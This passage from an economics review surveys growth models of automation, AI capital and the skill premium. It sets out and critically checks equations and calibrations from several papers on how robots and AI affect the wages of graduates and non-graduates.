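per generation, where n is population growth. With λ at 0.05 and φ at 0.7, a population that grows by 1 percent a year supports productivity growth of only about 0.17 percent a year. If the population stops growing, so eventually does exponential growth in productivity, since it depends on an ever larger number of researchers. Low birth rates would then slow the creation of machines and, with it, the rise of the skill premium.

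Evidence from recent decades suggests the opposite. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* reports that countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in output per working-age adult, and that American local areas with lower birth rates had faster wage growth. It attributes this to firms adopting labour-saving technology when young workers are scarce. Both effects may be real, because a shortage of young workers can encourage automation within decades, while a shortage of researchers would take generations to affect growth.

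### Ageing and the cost of capital

In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Wabenga Yango (2026) reports that US fertility fell from about 3.6 children per woman in 1960 to 1.62 in 2023, and that the share of Americans aged 65 and over is likely to rise from 17 percent in 2022 to about 23 percent in 2050. Wabenga Yango builds an overlapping-generations model in which people choose how many children to have and firms use both traditional capital and what the paper calls AI capital. The model has only one kind of worker, so it has no skill premium, and its AI capital competes with all workers instead of mainly with graduates.

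In this model, AI and ageing have opposite effects on interest rates. More productive AI makes firms want more capital, which raises the return on saving. Longer lives make people save more for retirement, which lowers it. Longer lives also reduce the number of children. With logarithmic utility, the household's choices imply that the number of children is

n = (1 + d/w)/[κ·(2 + βγ)]

where κ is the share of a parent's time that each child takes, γ is the chance of surviving into retirement, and d is the income that workers receive as dividends. If γ rises, people spend more on their own old age and have fewer children.

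The wage almost cancels out of this formula because higher pay lets parents afford more children but also increases the pay they give up to spend time with them. In Wabenga Yango's simulations, AI slightly raises the number of children because dividends rise faster than wages.

The production function is similar to that of the earlier robot models:

Y = K^α·[H^ρ + (φ·G)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

H is hours of work, G is AI capital, φ now stands for the productivity of AI capital, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital is 1/(1 − ρ). As in the model of Berg and colleagues, more AI capital lowers the wage only if this elasticity is high enough, here above 1/α, or about 3. More AI capital lowers workers' share of income if the elasticity is above 1. Wabenga Yango sets the elasticity at 2. With traditional capital and working hours held fixed, 10 percent more AI capital then raises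 output by 1.38 percent and wages by 0.35 percent, and lowers workers' share of income by about 1 percent.

Wabenga Yango justifies an elasticity of 2 with estimates between 0.4 and 1.3, but these estimates are for capital in general, most of which does not replace workers. With the elasticity of 4 that Bloom and colleagues use between robots and low-skilled workers, the same 10 percent increase would lower wages by about 0.16 percent.

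The sizes of the simulated effects deserve less confidence than their directions. Each household has two children, and each child later forms a household, so the workforce doubles every generation, which is an odd assumption for a study of ageing. The calibration also uses annual depreciation rates of 8 and 12 percent, although a lifetime in the model lasts only two periods. Wabenga Yango attributes nearly 96 percent of the variation in output to changes in longevity and the rest to AI. But this calculation assumes that both shocks have a standard deviation of 1 percent, even though the productivity of AI could double while a survival rate of 93 percent can rise only a little.

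Ageing can still raise the skill premium, even with no new inventions, if people save more and the interest rate falls. In Prettner and Strulik's model, a lower rate makes machines cheaper to use. If savings grow by a factor of 1.6 over a generation instead of 2, or about 1.9 percent a year instead of 2.8, the contribution of machines to production rises by 31 percent. Once machines do most of the work, graduates' wages rise by nearly as much, while non-graduates' wages stay the same.

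More people may also choose to study if they expect to live longer, since a graduate's wage pays for a longer retirement. With the corrected education threshold and a skill premium of 10, raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the share of graduates from 19 to 25 percent. The printed formula gives a slight fall instead, which cannot be right when people care more about the future. The extra graduates would offset part of the effect of cheaper machines, but only until the ability floor is reached.

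### If machines could also replace graduates

Prettner and Strulik note that their model leaves out low-skilled jobs that are difficult to automate and has no separate service sector. They expect that adding one would change little, since machines may also take over service work such as driving a taxi.

They call it a more serious simplification that machines cannot do graduates' work. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say that allowing artificial intelligence to automate some high-skilled jobs would not change the main results. A small change to their production function makes it possible to check this:

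Y = (Lₛ^(1−α) + Σzⱼ^(1−α))·(Lᵤ^α + Σxᵢ^α)

The new machines, zⱼ, replace graduates in the same way as the original machines, xᵢ, replace non-graduates. If the original machines come to contribute as much as all non-graduates do, the second bracket doubles. This doubles graduates' wages and the skill premium but leaves non-graduates' wages unchanged, as in the original model. If the new machines then come to contribute as much as all graduates in production, the first bracket doubles. This doubles non-graduates' wages and leaves graduates' wages at their new level, so both groups earn twice their original wages and the premium returns to its original level.

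In general, the premium changes with the ratio of the two brackets. If only a limited number of graduates' tasks can ever be automated, the first bracket eventually stops growing. The premium then resumes its rise, though from a lower level than it would have reached, so Prettner and Strulik are right that the main results survive. If machines for graduates' work multiply as fast as other machines, the premium stops rising and non-graduates' wages grow with the economy. If they multiply faster, the premium falls, and fewer young people have a reason to go to college.

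This extension keeps the original assumption that each kind of machine leaves the wages of the workers it replaces unchanged. If machines were closer substitutes for graduates, graduates' wages could fall in absolute terms, as low-skilled workers' wages did in the robot models. The extension also assumes that only people do research. If machines could also do research, the number of graduates would no longer limit the pace of invention, and the link from education to faster automation would weaken.

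The premium therefore rises endlessly only if graduates are safe from automation. That assumption fits industrial robots that weld and pack much better than it fits software that writes reports and computer code. Prettner and Strulik also propose a version in which newer types of machines replace high-skilled workers to a greater degree than older types do. In that version, the same degree could protect one generation from automation but not the next.

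## New products against automation

In Prettner and Strulik's model, research only creates machines that replace workers. Hémous and Olsen (2022), in *The Rise of the Machines*, add research that creates new products. People make each new product at first, and the firm that owns it may later pay to automate it. Their 2016 working paper of the same title uses the telephone as an example. The telephone created jobs for switchboard operators. The United States still had 421,000 operators in 1970, but machines have since taken over most of their work.

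The households in this model live forever, so "generations" here means only the passage of decades.

### Why higher wages lead to automation

The economy combines N products into a final good, and the elasticity of substitution between products is σ. A firm that has not automated its product makes it with l low-skilled and h high-skilled workers:

y = l^β·h^(1−β)

Automation lets the firm replace low-skilled workers with machines, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is ε. Machines cannot replace high-skilled workers. One machine always costs as much as one unit of the final good. Only high-skilled workers do research, so when more of them work on automation, fewer are left to invent or make products. The examples below set β to 2/3, σ to 3 and ε to 4, the illustrative values in the online appendix to Hémous and Olsen (2020).

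Let m be the amount that an automated firm spends on machines for each dollar it spends on low-skilled workers. Its profit, divided by that of a non-automated firm, is

(1 + m)^(β(σ−1)/(ε−1)), with m = φ·wᵤ^(ε−1)

where φ measures the productivity of machines and wᵤ is the low-skilled wage. At the wage where m equals 1, an automated firm earns 36 percent more than a non-automated one. At twice that wage it earns 166 percent more, and at a tenth of it only 0.04 percent more. Firms compare this gain with the wages of the researchers they would have to hire, so when low-skilled labour is cheap they leave their products as they are.

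Patent data support this part of the model. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 41 countries to estimate how firms that invent machinery respond to the wages their customers pay. It identifies automation patents by technology classes in which words such as "robot" are especially common. In the 2024 version of the paper, automation patents rise by 2 to 5 percent when customers' low-skilled wages rise by 1 percent, while other machinery patents do not respond. In the illustrative model, the rate at which firms automate rises by about 3 percent when the low-skilled wage rises by 1 percent, as long as wages are low. It is less clear whether high-skilled wages have a similar effect on AI, and the researchers call for more work on this in the University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*.

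### Three phases

Hémous and Olsen simulate an economy that starts with low wages and almost no automation. The exact figures for the third phase in the table follow from their equations.

| | First phase | Second phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 0 to 100 | 100 to 250 | After 250 |
| Share of products automated | Near zero | Rising | About 85% |
| Low-skilled wage growth per year | About 2% | Falls to about 1% | 1.0% |
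| High-skilled wage growth per year | About 2% | Rises to almost 4% | 2.3% |
| Skill premium | Stable | Rises fastest | Rises more slowly |

At the start, automated firms would earn only 0.004 percent more than others, so hardly any firm automates. New products raise the demand for high- and low-skilled workers equally, and the skill premium stays constant. After about a century of such growth, low-skilled labour is expensive enough to make automation worthwhile.

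In the second phase, firms that automate need fewer low-skilled workers, and the displaced workers move to products that still depend on people. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, high-skilled wages and the skill premium rise, while low-skilled wages can rise or fall. In this simulation, new products keep low-skilled wages growing slowly.

Low-skilled wages fall only if automation spreads very quickly. Hémous and Olsen produce a short decline by assuming that automation gets easier as firms automate more products. Without that assumption, they need extreme parameter values, including an elasticity of substitution of 73 between machines and low-skilled workers. Any decline in their model is temporary because lower wages weaken the incentive to automate, and if the price of machines is constant, a lasting fall in wages would eliminate that incentive. In several of the robot models, low-skilled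 wages never recover because no new products create work for the people robots replaced.

In the third phase, firms continue to automate, but the automated share of products stops rising. Each year firms automate about 9 percent of the products that still depend on people, so a new product keeps its low-skilled jobs for about eleven years on average. The number of products grows by 1.5 percent a year, and all the new ones start without machines. The two flows balance when about 85 percent of products are automated.

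Spending on automation can therefore stay high while the premium rises more slowly. In the simulation, the premium rises fastest in year 180, but research continues to shift towards automation until year 192. Economic growth doesn't have to speed up either, and with other parameters it slows in the second phase because researchers move from inventing products to automation. This is another possible answer to the argument that slow productivity growth rules out automation as a cause of inequality.

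In a discussion of the model, Setty (2018) doubts that the third phase will arrive soon, or at all. The cost of automating a product rises with the wages of high-skilled researchers, which holds automation back. If machines could do this research, the second phase might continue until no low-skilled jobs remained.

The 2016 working paper adds a middle-skilled group whose work is harder to automate. Firms automate low-skilled work from about year 200 and middle-skilled work from about year 300. Middle-skilled wages then grow more slowly than low-skilled wages for a time, much as they have in the United States since the 1990s. The paper's explanation for this slower growth is rather fragile, because the pattern nearly disappears unless automation gets easier as it spreads.

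### How fast each wage grows in the long run

High-skilled workers receive a fixed share of the sales of every product, with or without machines. Their wages therefore grow as fast as output:

gₛ = g_Y = g_N/[(1 − β)(σ − 1)]

where g_N is the growth rate of the number of products.

Low-skilled workers eventually earn almost all their income from non-automated products, because automated firms replace more of them as wages rise. Suppose the low-skilled wage rises by 1 percent. The costs of non-automated firms then rise by β percent relative to those of automated firms, and customers respond by reducing their relative purchases. The non-automated firms' share of total sales falls by β(σ − 1) percent. Low-skilled workers receive a fixed part of these sales, so for their wage to rise by 1 percent, total output must grow by 1 + β(σ − 1) percent. This gives

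gᵤ = g_Y/[1 + β(σ − 1)]

In the example, low-skilled wages grow 1.0 percent a year and high-skilled wages grow 2.3 percent, a ratio of 3/7, so the skill premium rises by nearly half every thirty years. The gap is wider if customers switch easily between products (a high σ) or if low-skilled labour is a large part of costs (a high β). The elasticity between machines and workers, ε, does not matter here because the workers' income comes from products made without machines.

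In one extension of the model, people can take high-skilled jobs when the skill premium makes it worthwhile, and nearly everyone eventually does. With Hémous and Olsen's illustrative values, the wages of the remaining low-skilled workers then grow at 49 percent of the high-skilled rate, compared with 43 percent without this change.

The other change is to let machines get cheaper relative to consumer goods, which makes non-automated firms lose customers faster. By the same reasoning, low-skilled wages in the example fall forever if the relative price of machines drops by more than about 1.7 percent a year. Hémous and Olsen accept that a permanent fall in wages is possible here, and point out that the price of computing power has dropped dramatically over the past fifty years. The result that low-skilled wages must grow in the long run therefore depends on an assumption about machine prices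 that fits computers poorly.

The model's account of saving is also unrealistic. Low-skilled households save more because they foresee that their wages will lag. Eventually they own more than all of the economy's net wealth, and high-skilled households are in debt to them. Hémous and Olsen call this counterfactual, but argue that more realistic saving would not change their main results, which concern production. This is plausible even if people save only from wages, because high-skilled wages in the model grow as fast as output and could continue to pay for investment.

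### Why better automation can raise low-skilled wages

If researchers in the example become twice as productive at automating products, long-run output growth rises from 2.3 to 3.0 percent a year, and low-skilled wage growth rises from 1.0 to 1.3 percent.

Low-skilled workers gain from faster automation because it makes inventing products more profitable. In the long run, almost all of a new product's value comes from the profits it will earn after automation. If automation comes sooner, the product is worth more today, so firms invent more products, and each one needs low-skilled workers for its first few years.

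The gain takes a long time to arrive. Better automation also makes the second phase start earlier, so low-skilled wages are at first lower than they would have been. The skill premium grows faster even in the long run, at 1.7 percent a year instead of 1.3 percent.

Once automation is under way, low-skilled workers' wages grow faster in the long run if it is quick, but they would grow fastest if it had never started. In the first phase, their wages grew by about 2.2 percent a year, because the number of products grew by 4.3 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent.

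Hémous and Olsen use a version of the model fitted to the United States to compare two 25 percent taxes, both introduced in 2013. A tax on using machines raises low-skilled wages by 2 percent at once and by more later, because it moves high-skilled workers into inventing products. A tax on automation research raises low-skilled wages slightly at first but eventually lowers them. This tax makes new products less profitable, and after thirty years there are 5 percent fewer of them. In this model, a government that wants to help low-skilled workers should therefore tax the use of machines rather than automation research.

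### The fit to American data

For the calibration, Hémous and Olsen treat machines as a lasting capital stock and assume that firms need high-skilled workers to use them. They choose parameters to match four American series: the skill premium, labour's share of income and output per hour from 1963 to 2012, and the ratio of equipment and software to GDP up to 2000. They set the relative number of graduates to its actual path. When measuring fit, they give the labour share ten times as much weight as output per hour, and the skill premium at least four times as much.

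Hémous and Olsen report that their model reproduces the paths of the skill premium, the labour share and productivity. It also offers an explanation for the slower rise of the premium since the mid-1990s, which they find puzzling because innovation was most directed towards automation at that time. In their model, the premium can rise more slowly even when innovation is directed towards automation, because much of the research in a highly automated economy only keeps up with the arrival of new products. By their account, the model of Krusell and colleagues can produce a lasting fall in the labour share only in versions where faster progress in equipment also makes the premium rise faster.

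Fitting these series is an easy test, because the model has 15 free parameters and most of the series move fairly smoothly. The 2016 working paper, which used a simpler production function, predicted a 14-point fall in the labour share, compared with an actual fall of 5 points. The published version does better partly because it assumes that high-skilled workers account for 73 percent of the cost of the machine work that replaces low-skilled workers. Hémous and Olsen explain that the fall in the labour share largely determines this figure. The figure seems high for industrial robots but may be more reasonable for software. They also acknowledge that their estimate of depreciation lies outside the usual range.

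Another of their exercises is more persuasive. They drop the theory of innovation and let the number of products and the automated share follow whatever paths best fit the data. The best-fitting path for the automated share is very similar to the path that firms' incentives generate in the full model. A version with a constant automated share needs an elasticity of substitution of 39 between machines and low-skilled workers, and it fits the equipment data less well. Both findings depend on the production function being right, but they suggest that explaining the American data requires a rising share of automated products, not just more machines doing the same jobs.

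The fitted parameters imply a milder future than the illustrative ones. Low-skilled wages grow at about 80 percent of the high-skilled rate in the long run, because rising high-skilled wages also make automation more expensive. If output per person grows by 2 percent a year, the skill premium rises by about 0.4 percent a year, just over half the rate between 1979 and 2017. Labour's share of income, which was never below 57 percent in the data, eventually falls to slightly more than half.

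### New tasks that replace old ones

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) also lets firms choose between automating existing work and creating new work. Its new tasks are more complex versions of old tasks and replace them, whereas Hémous and Olsen's new products add to existing ones. Workers are more productive in newer tasks, but machines are not.

In this model, automation lowers the cost of labour, which makes further automation less attractive and new tasks for workers more profitable. After a burst of automation, the economy therefore tends to return to a balanced growth path with a constant labour share. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms automate every task. In a research brief on the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo say the pull towards balanced growth is powerful but not guaranteed to be strong enough.

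In Hémous and Olsen's model, new products also stabilise labour's total share of income, but the part going to low-skilled workers shrinks towards zero. Low-skilled workers are no better at making new products than old ones, so they become steadily more expensive compared with machines. If each new product raised their productivity enough, their wages could keep pace with output.

The models also differ in who does the new work. Hémous and Olsen assume that both high-skilled and low-skilled workers make each new product, and that low-skilled workers receive the same share of its labour costs as in any other non-automated product. Acemoglu and Restrepo's main model has only one kind of worker. In their extension with two skill levels, high-skilled workers have the advantage in new tasks, so creating tasks faster raises inequality for a time, just as faster automation does. Inequality can stabilise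 later if new tasks become standardised enough for low-skilled workers to do them well.

Hémous and Olsen object that a model in which the economy always returns to a balanced growth path cannot explain a skill premium that rises for decades, unless something outside the model keeps moving the economy away from that path. Their model explains such a rise but has no mechanism to end it.

### If new products start out automated

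Hémous and Olsen assume that workers make every new product at first, because they can deal with unforeseen problems while machines need a settled routine. They also consider the case where firms can automate a product only when they launch it. The economy still goes through the same three phases, because low-skilled wages determine whether automation is profitable.

The number of new products that start without machines matters more. The table uses their equations to compare long-run wages when different shares of new products start out automated. It holds fixed the number of products, the rate at which firms automate the rest, and the number of high-skilled workers in production. Wages are relative to the case in which no new products start out automated.

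| New products automated from the start | Products still made without machines | Low-skilled wage | High-skilled wage | Skill premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 7% | 76 | 113 | 150 |
| Nine in ten | 1.5% | 38 | 124 | 323 |

Low-skilled wages grow at 1.0 percent a year in all three rows because some products always need people, but their level is much lower when few products do. At that growth rate, low-skilled workers in the last row would need almost a century to reach the wage in the first row. The table probably overstates the loss somewhat, because products that earn high profits immediately would encourage firms to invent more of them.

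If every new product starts out automated, the growth rate falls too. Low-skilled workers can then work only in firms that can replace them with machines, and their wages grow at g_Y/ε, or about 0.6 percent a year in the example. If machines are also perfect substitutes for them, their wages stop growing and settle at the cost of a machine that does the same work.

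## AI as a second kind of automation capital

In most of the models so far, machines replace low-skilled workers but not graduates, so adding machines raises the skill premium unless more people train. Bloom and colleagues add AI capital, G, which does the work of graduates. In their model, robots raise the premium and AI can lower it, so the premium's long-run path depends on how fast savers accumulate each kind of machine and how well each replaces workers.

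### A machine for each kind of worker

Low-skilled workers and robots together produce low-skill work, U. High-skilled workers and AI together produce high-skill work, S:

U = [a·Lᵤ^θ + (1 − a)·P^θ]^(1/θ)

S = [b·Lₛ^φ + (1 − b)·G^φ]^(1/φ)

Firms then combine the two with traditional capital:

Y = K^α·[c·U^γ + (1 − c)·S^γ]^((1−α)/γ)

The weights a, b and c lie between 0 and 1. The exponent θ determines how easily robots replace low-skilled workers, φ how easily AI replaces high-skilled workers, and γ how easily low-skill work replaces high-skill work. Differentiating Y with respect to each kind of labour and dividing the results gives the skill premium:

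wₛ/wᵤ = [b(1 − c)/(a·c)]·[Lᵤ^(1−θ)·U^(θ−γ)]/[Lₛ^(1−φ)·S^(φ−γ)]

As before, traditional capital cancels out, and robots raise the premium if θ > γ. AI enters only through S, which is in the denominator, so more AI lowers the premium if and only if φ > γ, that is, if AI replaces graduates more easily than low-skill work does.

AI has two opposing effects on graduates' relative pay. It makes high-skill work more plentiful, which lowers its price relative to low-skill work. But graduates also have more AI to work with, so each adds more to S. Bloom and colleagues set φ at 1/2 and γ at 1/3. If AI then increases S by 10 percent, the relative price of high-skill work falls by 6.2 percent and each graduate's contribution to S rises by 4.9 percent, so the premium falls by 1.6 percent. If φ were below γ, productivity would rise by more than the price fell, and AI would raise the premium.

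### The calibration

Bloom and colleagues use American data for 2019, with 98.3 million low-skilled workers, 58.4 million graduates and robots worth $17.3 billion. Their φ implies an elasticity of substitution of 2 between AI and graduates, half the elasticity between robots and low-skilled workers. The weights are 0.9 for a, 0.95 for b and 2/3 for c. They vary only the stock of AI.

| Stock of AI | Skill premium |
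|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
| Half the value of the robots | 1.70 |
| Equal to the robots | 1.62 |
| Twice the value of the robots | 1.52 |

The first units of AI lower the premium the most, because graduates become relatively scarcer in high-skill work as AI spreads. The size of the fall also depends heavily on φ, as Bloom and colleagues warn. If φ were 0.4 instead of 0.5, a stock of AI equal to the stock of robots would lower the premium by 7 percent, compared with 19 percent in the table.

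Behind the fall to 1.62, their equations imply an 8 percent rise in low-skilled wages and a 12.5 percent fall in high-skilled wages. The low-skilled wage rises because AI makes high-skill work cheaper, and low-skilled workers are more productive when firms have more of it. The fall in high-skilled wages is less certain. An appendix to the 2023 version by Bloom and colleagues gives φ > γ as the condition for it, but that is the condition for a fall in the premium. With traditional capital fixed, differentiating the high-skilled wage gives a stricter one:

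φ > γ + (1 − α − γ)·s

where s is the share of high-skill work in the combined value of high- and low-skill work. In the calibration this share is only 16 percent before AI arrives, and the condition holds easily. But graduates who make up 37 percent of workers and earn twice as much as everyone else receive 54 percent of all wages. If s were 54 percent, φ would have to exceed 0.51, and AI with a φ of 0.5 would slightly raise graduates' wages while still lowering the premium.

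The share is so low because the function combines workers counted in persons with machines counted in dollars. Robots worth about $176 per low-skilled worker receive 47 percent of all income, while the two groups of workers together receive only 19 percent. If the robots were counted as about 330,000 machines, the same weights would give an initial premium of 0.72. Other weights could correct this, and the condition φ > γ does not depend on the weights. The table is therefore useful mainly for showing the direction of the effect.

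### When both stocks grow

Savers who can buy AI will probably keep buying robots too. Bloom and colleagues expect growth in robots to offset some of AI's effect on the skill premium. They leave the accumulation of both stocks to future work, but their production function is enough to calculate what would happen if both grew.

A low-skilled worker earns [a/(1 − a)]·(P/Lᵤ)^(1−θ) times as much as one unit of robots. A graduate earns [b/(1 − b)]·(G/Lₛ)^(1−φ) times as much as one unit of AI. The no-arbitrage condition requires robots and AI to earn the same return, so dividing one expression by the other gives the premium:

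wₛ/wᵤ = [b(1 − a)/(a(1 − b))]·(G/Lₛ)^(1−φ)/(P/Lᵤ)^(1−θ)

Equal returns also bring the ratio G/P to a constant as the two stocks grow. If both stocks then double, the numerator of the premium rises by a factor of 2^(1−φ) and the denominator by 2^(1−θ). The premium is therefore proportional to the size of the stocks raised to the power θ − φ.

With θ at 3/4 and φ at 1/2, this power is 1/4, and the premium eventually rises by 78 percent for every tenfold increase in both stocks. Both groups become scarcer relative to the machines that compete with them, but graduates benefit more from this scarcity because AI substitutes for them less well than the other machines substitute for non-graduates.

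The next table shows how the skill premium changes as the stock of robots grows. All figures are calculated from Bloom and colleagues' production function and weights, with workers measured in persons and machines in dollars. One column keeps the stocks of robots and AI equal, as in one row of their table. In the last column, savers choose the stock of AI at which AI and robots earn the same return.

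| Stock of robots | No AI | AI equal to robots | Equal returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 level | 2.00 | 1.62 | 1.90 |
| Ten times larger | 4.84 | 3.09 | 4.09 |
| A hundred times larger | 12.5 | 5.77 | 8.30 |

With equal returns, the stock of AI is initially only about 4 percent of the stock of robots and approaches 8 percent in the long run. This ratio is low because of the weights and does not indicate actual investment. AI keeps the skill premium lower than it would be with robots alone in every row, but the premium still rises in every column.

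If an economy suddenly acquired as much AI as it has robots, the skill premium would therefore fall from 2.00 to 1.62. It would return to 2.00 once both stocks had slightly more than doubled. If they grew by 5 percent a year, this would take about 16 years, and a tenfold increase would take 47. So a fall in the premium over the first decade or two of AI would not show that it will stay low.

### Which substitute is better

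The premium's long-run path depends on how φ compares with θ as well as γ. If φ lies between γ and θ, as Bloom and colleagues assume, AI lowers the premium when it arrives but only slows its rise in the long run. If φ is greater than θ, the premium eventually falls as both stocks grow. With φ at 0.9, each tenfold increase in both stocks would lower it by 29 percent. If φ equals θ, the premium settles at a constant level.

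When robots and AI are perfect substitutes for the workers they replace, the skill premium depends only on what the machines cost. Each worker earns the return on the machines that could do the same job, so if the AI needed to replace a graduate costs twice as much as the robots needed to replace a low-skilled worker, the graduate earns twice as much.

Bloom and colleagues assumed a value for φ rather than estimating it. They set it below θ because they thought AI replaces graduates less well than robots replace low-skilled workers. This was a reasonable guess in 2023, but AI can now do much more of graduates' work, which makes a higher value more plausible. However, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, fit a related function to data and find that AI complements the combination of high-skilled labour and equipment. If that is right, φ may be below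 γ, and AI would raise the premium from the start. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) similarly divides workers into cognitive and manual, and allows AI to be either a tool for cognitive workers or an agent that replaces them.

Improving AI affects the premium differently from adding more AI. If a dollar of AI comes to do ten times as much work while robots do not improve, savers end up with a much larger effective stock of AI. In the long run, the premium is multiplied by the improvement factor raised to the power −(φ − γ)/(1 − γ). With the values of Bloom and colleagues, this power is −1/4, so a tenfold improvement lowers the premium by 44 percent, exactly cancelling the effect of a tenfold increase in the stocks of machines. The premium would therefore fall even with their pessimistic φ if AI improved faster, relative to robots, than the stocks grew. Rapid progress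 in robots would push the premium up.

More education could also hold the premium down, but in the long-run phase, offsetting one tenfold increase in both stocks would require the graduate share of the workforce to rise from 37 to about 75 percent. A second tenfold increase would require many of the remaining low-skilled workers to train as well.

As in the models with robots alone, the capital stocks and the premium can grow forever only if people reinvest enough of the income from machines. If people save only from their wages, accumulation stops, because once the stocks are large, doubling every kind of capital raises even graduates' wages by only about 41 percent. The premium would then level off, possibly before recovering from its initial fall.

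### When AI makes difficult work easier

In these equations, workers without a degree cannot do a graduate's job, even with AI. Bloom and colleagues mention the economist David Autor's argument that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting people with less training do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and programmers.

In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) build a model in which this can happen. Workers have manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills, and each task requires a certain level of each skill on a scale from 1 to 7. Using the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979, they estimate that a worker one point short in one skill is 4.3 percent less productive at the task. The penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a worker two points short is 16 percent less productive.

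In this model, AI can make everyone faster at a task (augmentation), do the task alone (automation) or reduce the skill that the task requires (simplification). To measure these effects, Althoff and Reichardt asked language models to rate 19,530 tasks from an American database of occupations. In their moderate scenario, AI saves workers 25 percent of their time on average and can do 22 percent of tasks alone, and the most common change in required skill is a reduction of one point.

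They measure inequality by the 90–10 ratio, the wage of a worker near the top of the distribution divided by that of a worker near the bottom. The ratio falls by 13 percent if AI progress is slow, 24 percent if it is moderate and 33 percent if it is rapid. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly in the moderate scenario.

Simplification narrows wage gaps because low-skilled workers become more productive in their own occupations and can compete for jobs that used to be out of reach, which lowers relative pay in those jobs. Automation and augmentation have little effect on relative wages, mainly because prices adjust. Althoff and Reichardt set the elasticity of substitution between occupations at 1.57. If AI makes one occupation 20 percent more productive, the price of its output falls by about 11 percent, so relative wages there rise by only 7 percent even before other workers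 move in.

Average wages rise by 28 percent in the moderate scenario. Augmentation alone adds about 22 percent and automation 8 percent. Simplification subtracts about 3 percent, because people build skills by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them, and AI gives them fewer chances to do so by making tasks easier.

A graduate's advantage also depends on the subject studied, a difference that a single premium for all graduates would hide. In this model, verbal skills lose the most value and manual and mathematical skills lose the least, so degrees in law, political science and philosophy become less valuable relative to degrees in engineering and architecture.

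The gain in average wages depends heavily on the cost of adopting AI. Low-skilled workers have so far been slower to adopt it. From this gap, Althoff and Reichardt estimate that adoption costs between 22 and 28 percent of a worker's output, with the highest cost for those who learn most slowly. With these costs included, the 90–10 ratio falls by 15 percent instead of 24, and the gain in average wages shrinks to 0.3 percent. The costs should fall as people get used to the technology, so this wage gain is probably a lower bound.

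The main weakness is that the equalising effect depends on the language models' ratings of how much skill each task will require. Althoff and Reichardt check the ratings against experiments, expert opinion and job advertisements, but nobody can check a forecast of which skills future AI will make unnecessary. The model also takes the supply of capital as given. It has overlapping generations, but workers spend everything they earn, so it cannot be used to predict who will own the AI.

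### When people must supervise AI

Someone has to notice when AI is wrong, and this may require more skill than doing the work. Hidalgo-Pérez (2026), in *The AI-Driven Skill Premium*, makes this the centre of a model of workers in the same occupation. Once the technology is mature, AI changes the productivity of a worker with expertise h in proportion to

0.8 − 0.5/(h + 0.08)

The value of AI is its potential minus the cost of supervising it. This value is zero for a worker with expertise of about 0.545, which Hidalgo-Pérez places near the 40th percentile of expertise in an occupation, and firms invest in AI only for workers above that threshold. For a worker with expertise of 0.7, the value is 0.16. For a beginner with expertise of 0.15, it is −1.37, because checking the output costs more than the AI saves.

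Expertise also becomes obsolete faster as AI improves, so people must keep learning to stay above the threshold. Hidalgo-Pérez compares experienced workers who can spend half their time learning with others who can spare only 8 percent because they have little money or job security. In the simulation, the second group falls below the threshold after 2.6 years. Over ten years, the first group's wages rise by 13.5 percent and the second group's fall by 28.7 percent, so the wage ratio between the groups rises from 1.33 to 2.12.

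Much of this increase would occur without AI. If expertise became obsolete only at its normal rate, the ratio would still rise to about 1.83 under the same equations and starting values, because one group has six times as much learning time as the other. AI therefore accounts for a little more than a third of the rise. The learning times are assumptions, and 2.12 is not a forecast of the skill premium, since both groups may consist entirely of graduates.

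The idea of a supervision cost is more convincing than the numbers. It could explain why beginners gained the most from AI in some experiments. Hidalgo-Pérez argues that the threshold was low in 2023 because people could easily check a chatbot's answers, whereas AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own are harder to supervise. If supervision cost nothing, the threshold would disappear and everyone would gain from AI.

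Althoff and Reichardt's method could include this effect, because it also allows technology to raise the skill that a task requires. The disagreement is therefore about how skill requirements change when AI does most of a task and a person is responsible for the result. Simplification probably dominates where mistakes are obvious or minor, as in a routine letter. Supervision matters more where mistakes are subtle and serious, as in a legal contract or the design of a large software system. If AI also becomes good at checking its own work, the reward for human supervision may not last.

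Both effects can occur in one economy. Lu and Ma (2026), in *AI and Human Capital Accumulation*, study a model with three levels of skill in which AI narrows the premium for middle-skilled workers and increases the returns to top expertise. The premium for graduates as a whole could then stay almost unchanged while the gap between ordinary and outstanding graduates widened, a pattern that no single value of φ can represent.

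### When wages are a small part of income

The skill premium compares one wage with another, so it leaves out what the owners of machines earn and can miss changes in inequality. Suppose φ and θ are both 3/4 in Bloom and colleagues' production function. In the long run, a tenfold increase in all kinds of capital raises output tenfold and both wages by 78 percent. The premium does not change, but workers' share of income falls by 82 percent.

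Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, ask when workers' share of income falls to zero. Their model has one kind of labour and many tasks. Each year firms automate a fraction q of the tasks that still need people, so nearly all tasks are eventually automated but some always remain. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity σ below 1, unlike low- and high-skill work in the calibration of Bloom and colleagues. As capital accumulates, automated tasks become cheap and the remaining ones become a bottleneck, which raises wages. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which holds wages down.

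Workers' share of income stays constant if wages grow at the rate q/(1 − σ). With q at 0.9 percent a year and σ at 0.5, they must grow by 1.8 percent a year. Capital must accumulate fast enough to support this growth, and it cannot do so if

q > (1 − σ)·(A − δ − ρ)

where A is the output of a unit of capital once machines do everything, δ is the rate of depreciation and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. Above this speed, all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. For some parameter values workers' share can vanish even at lower speeds, because poorer workers choose longer hours and the extra labour depresses wages further.

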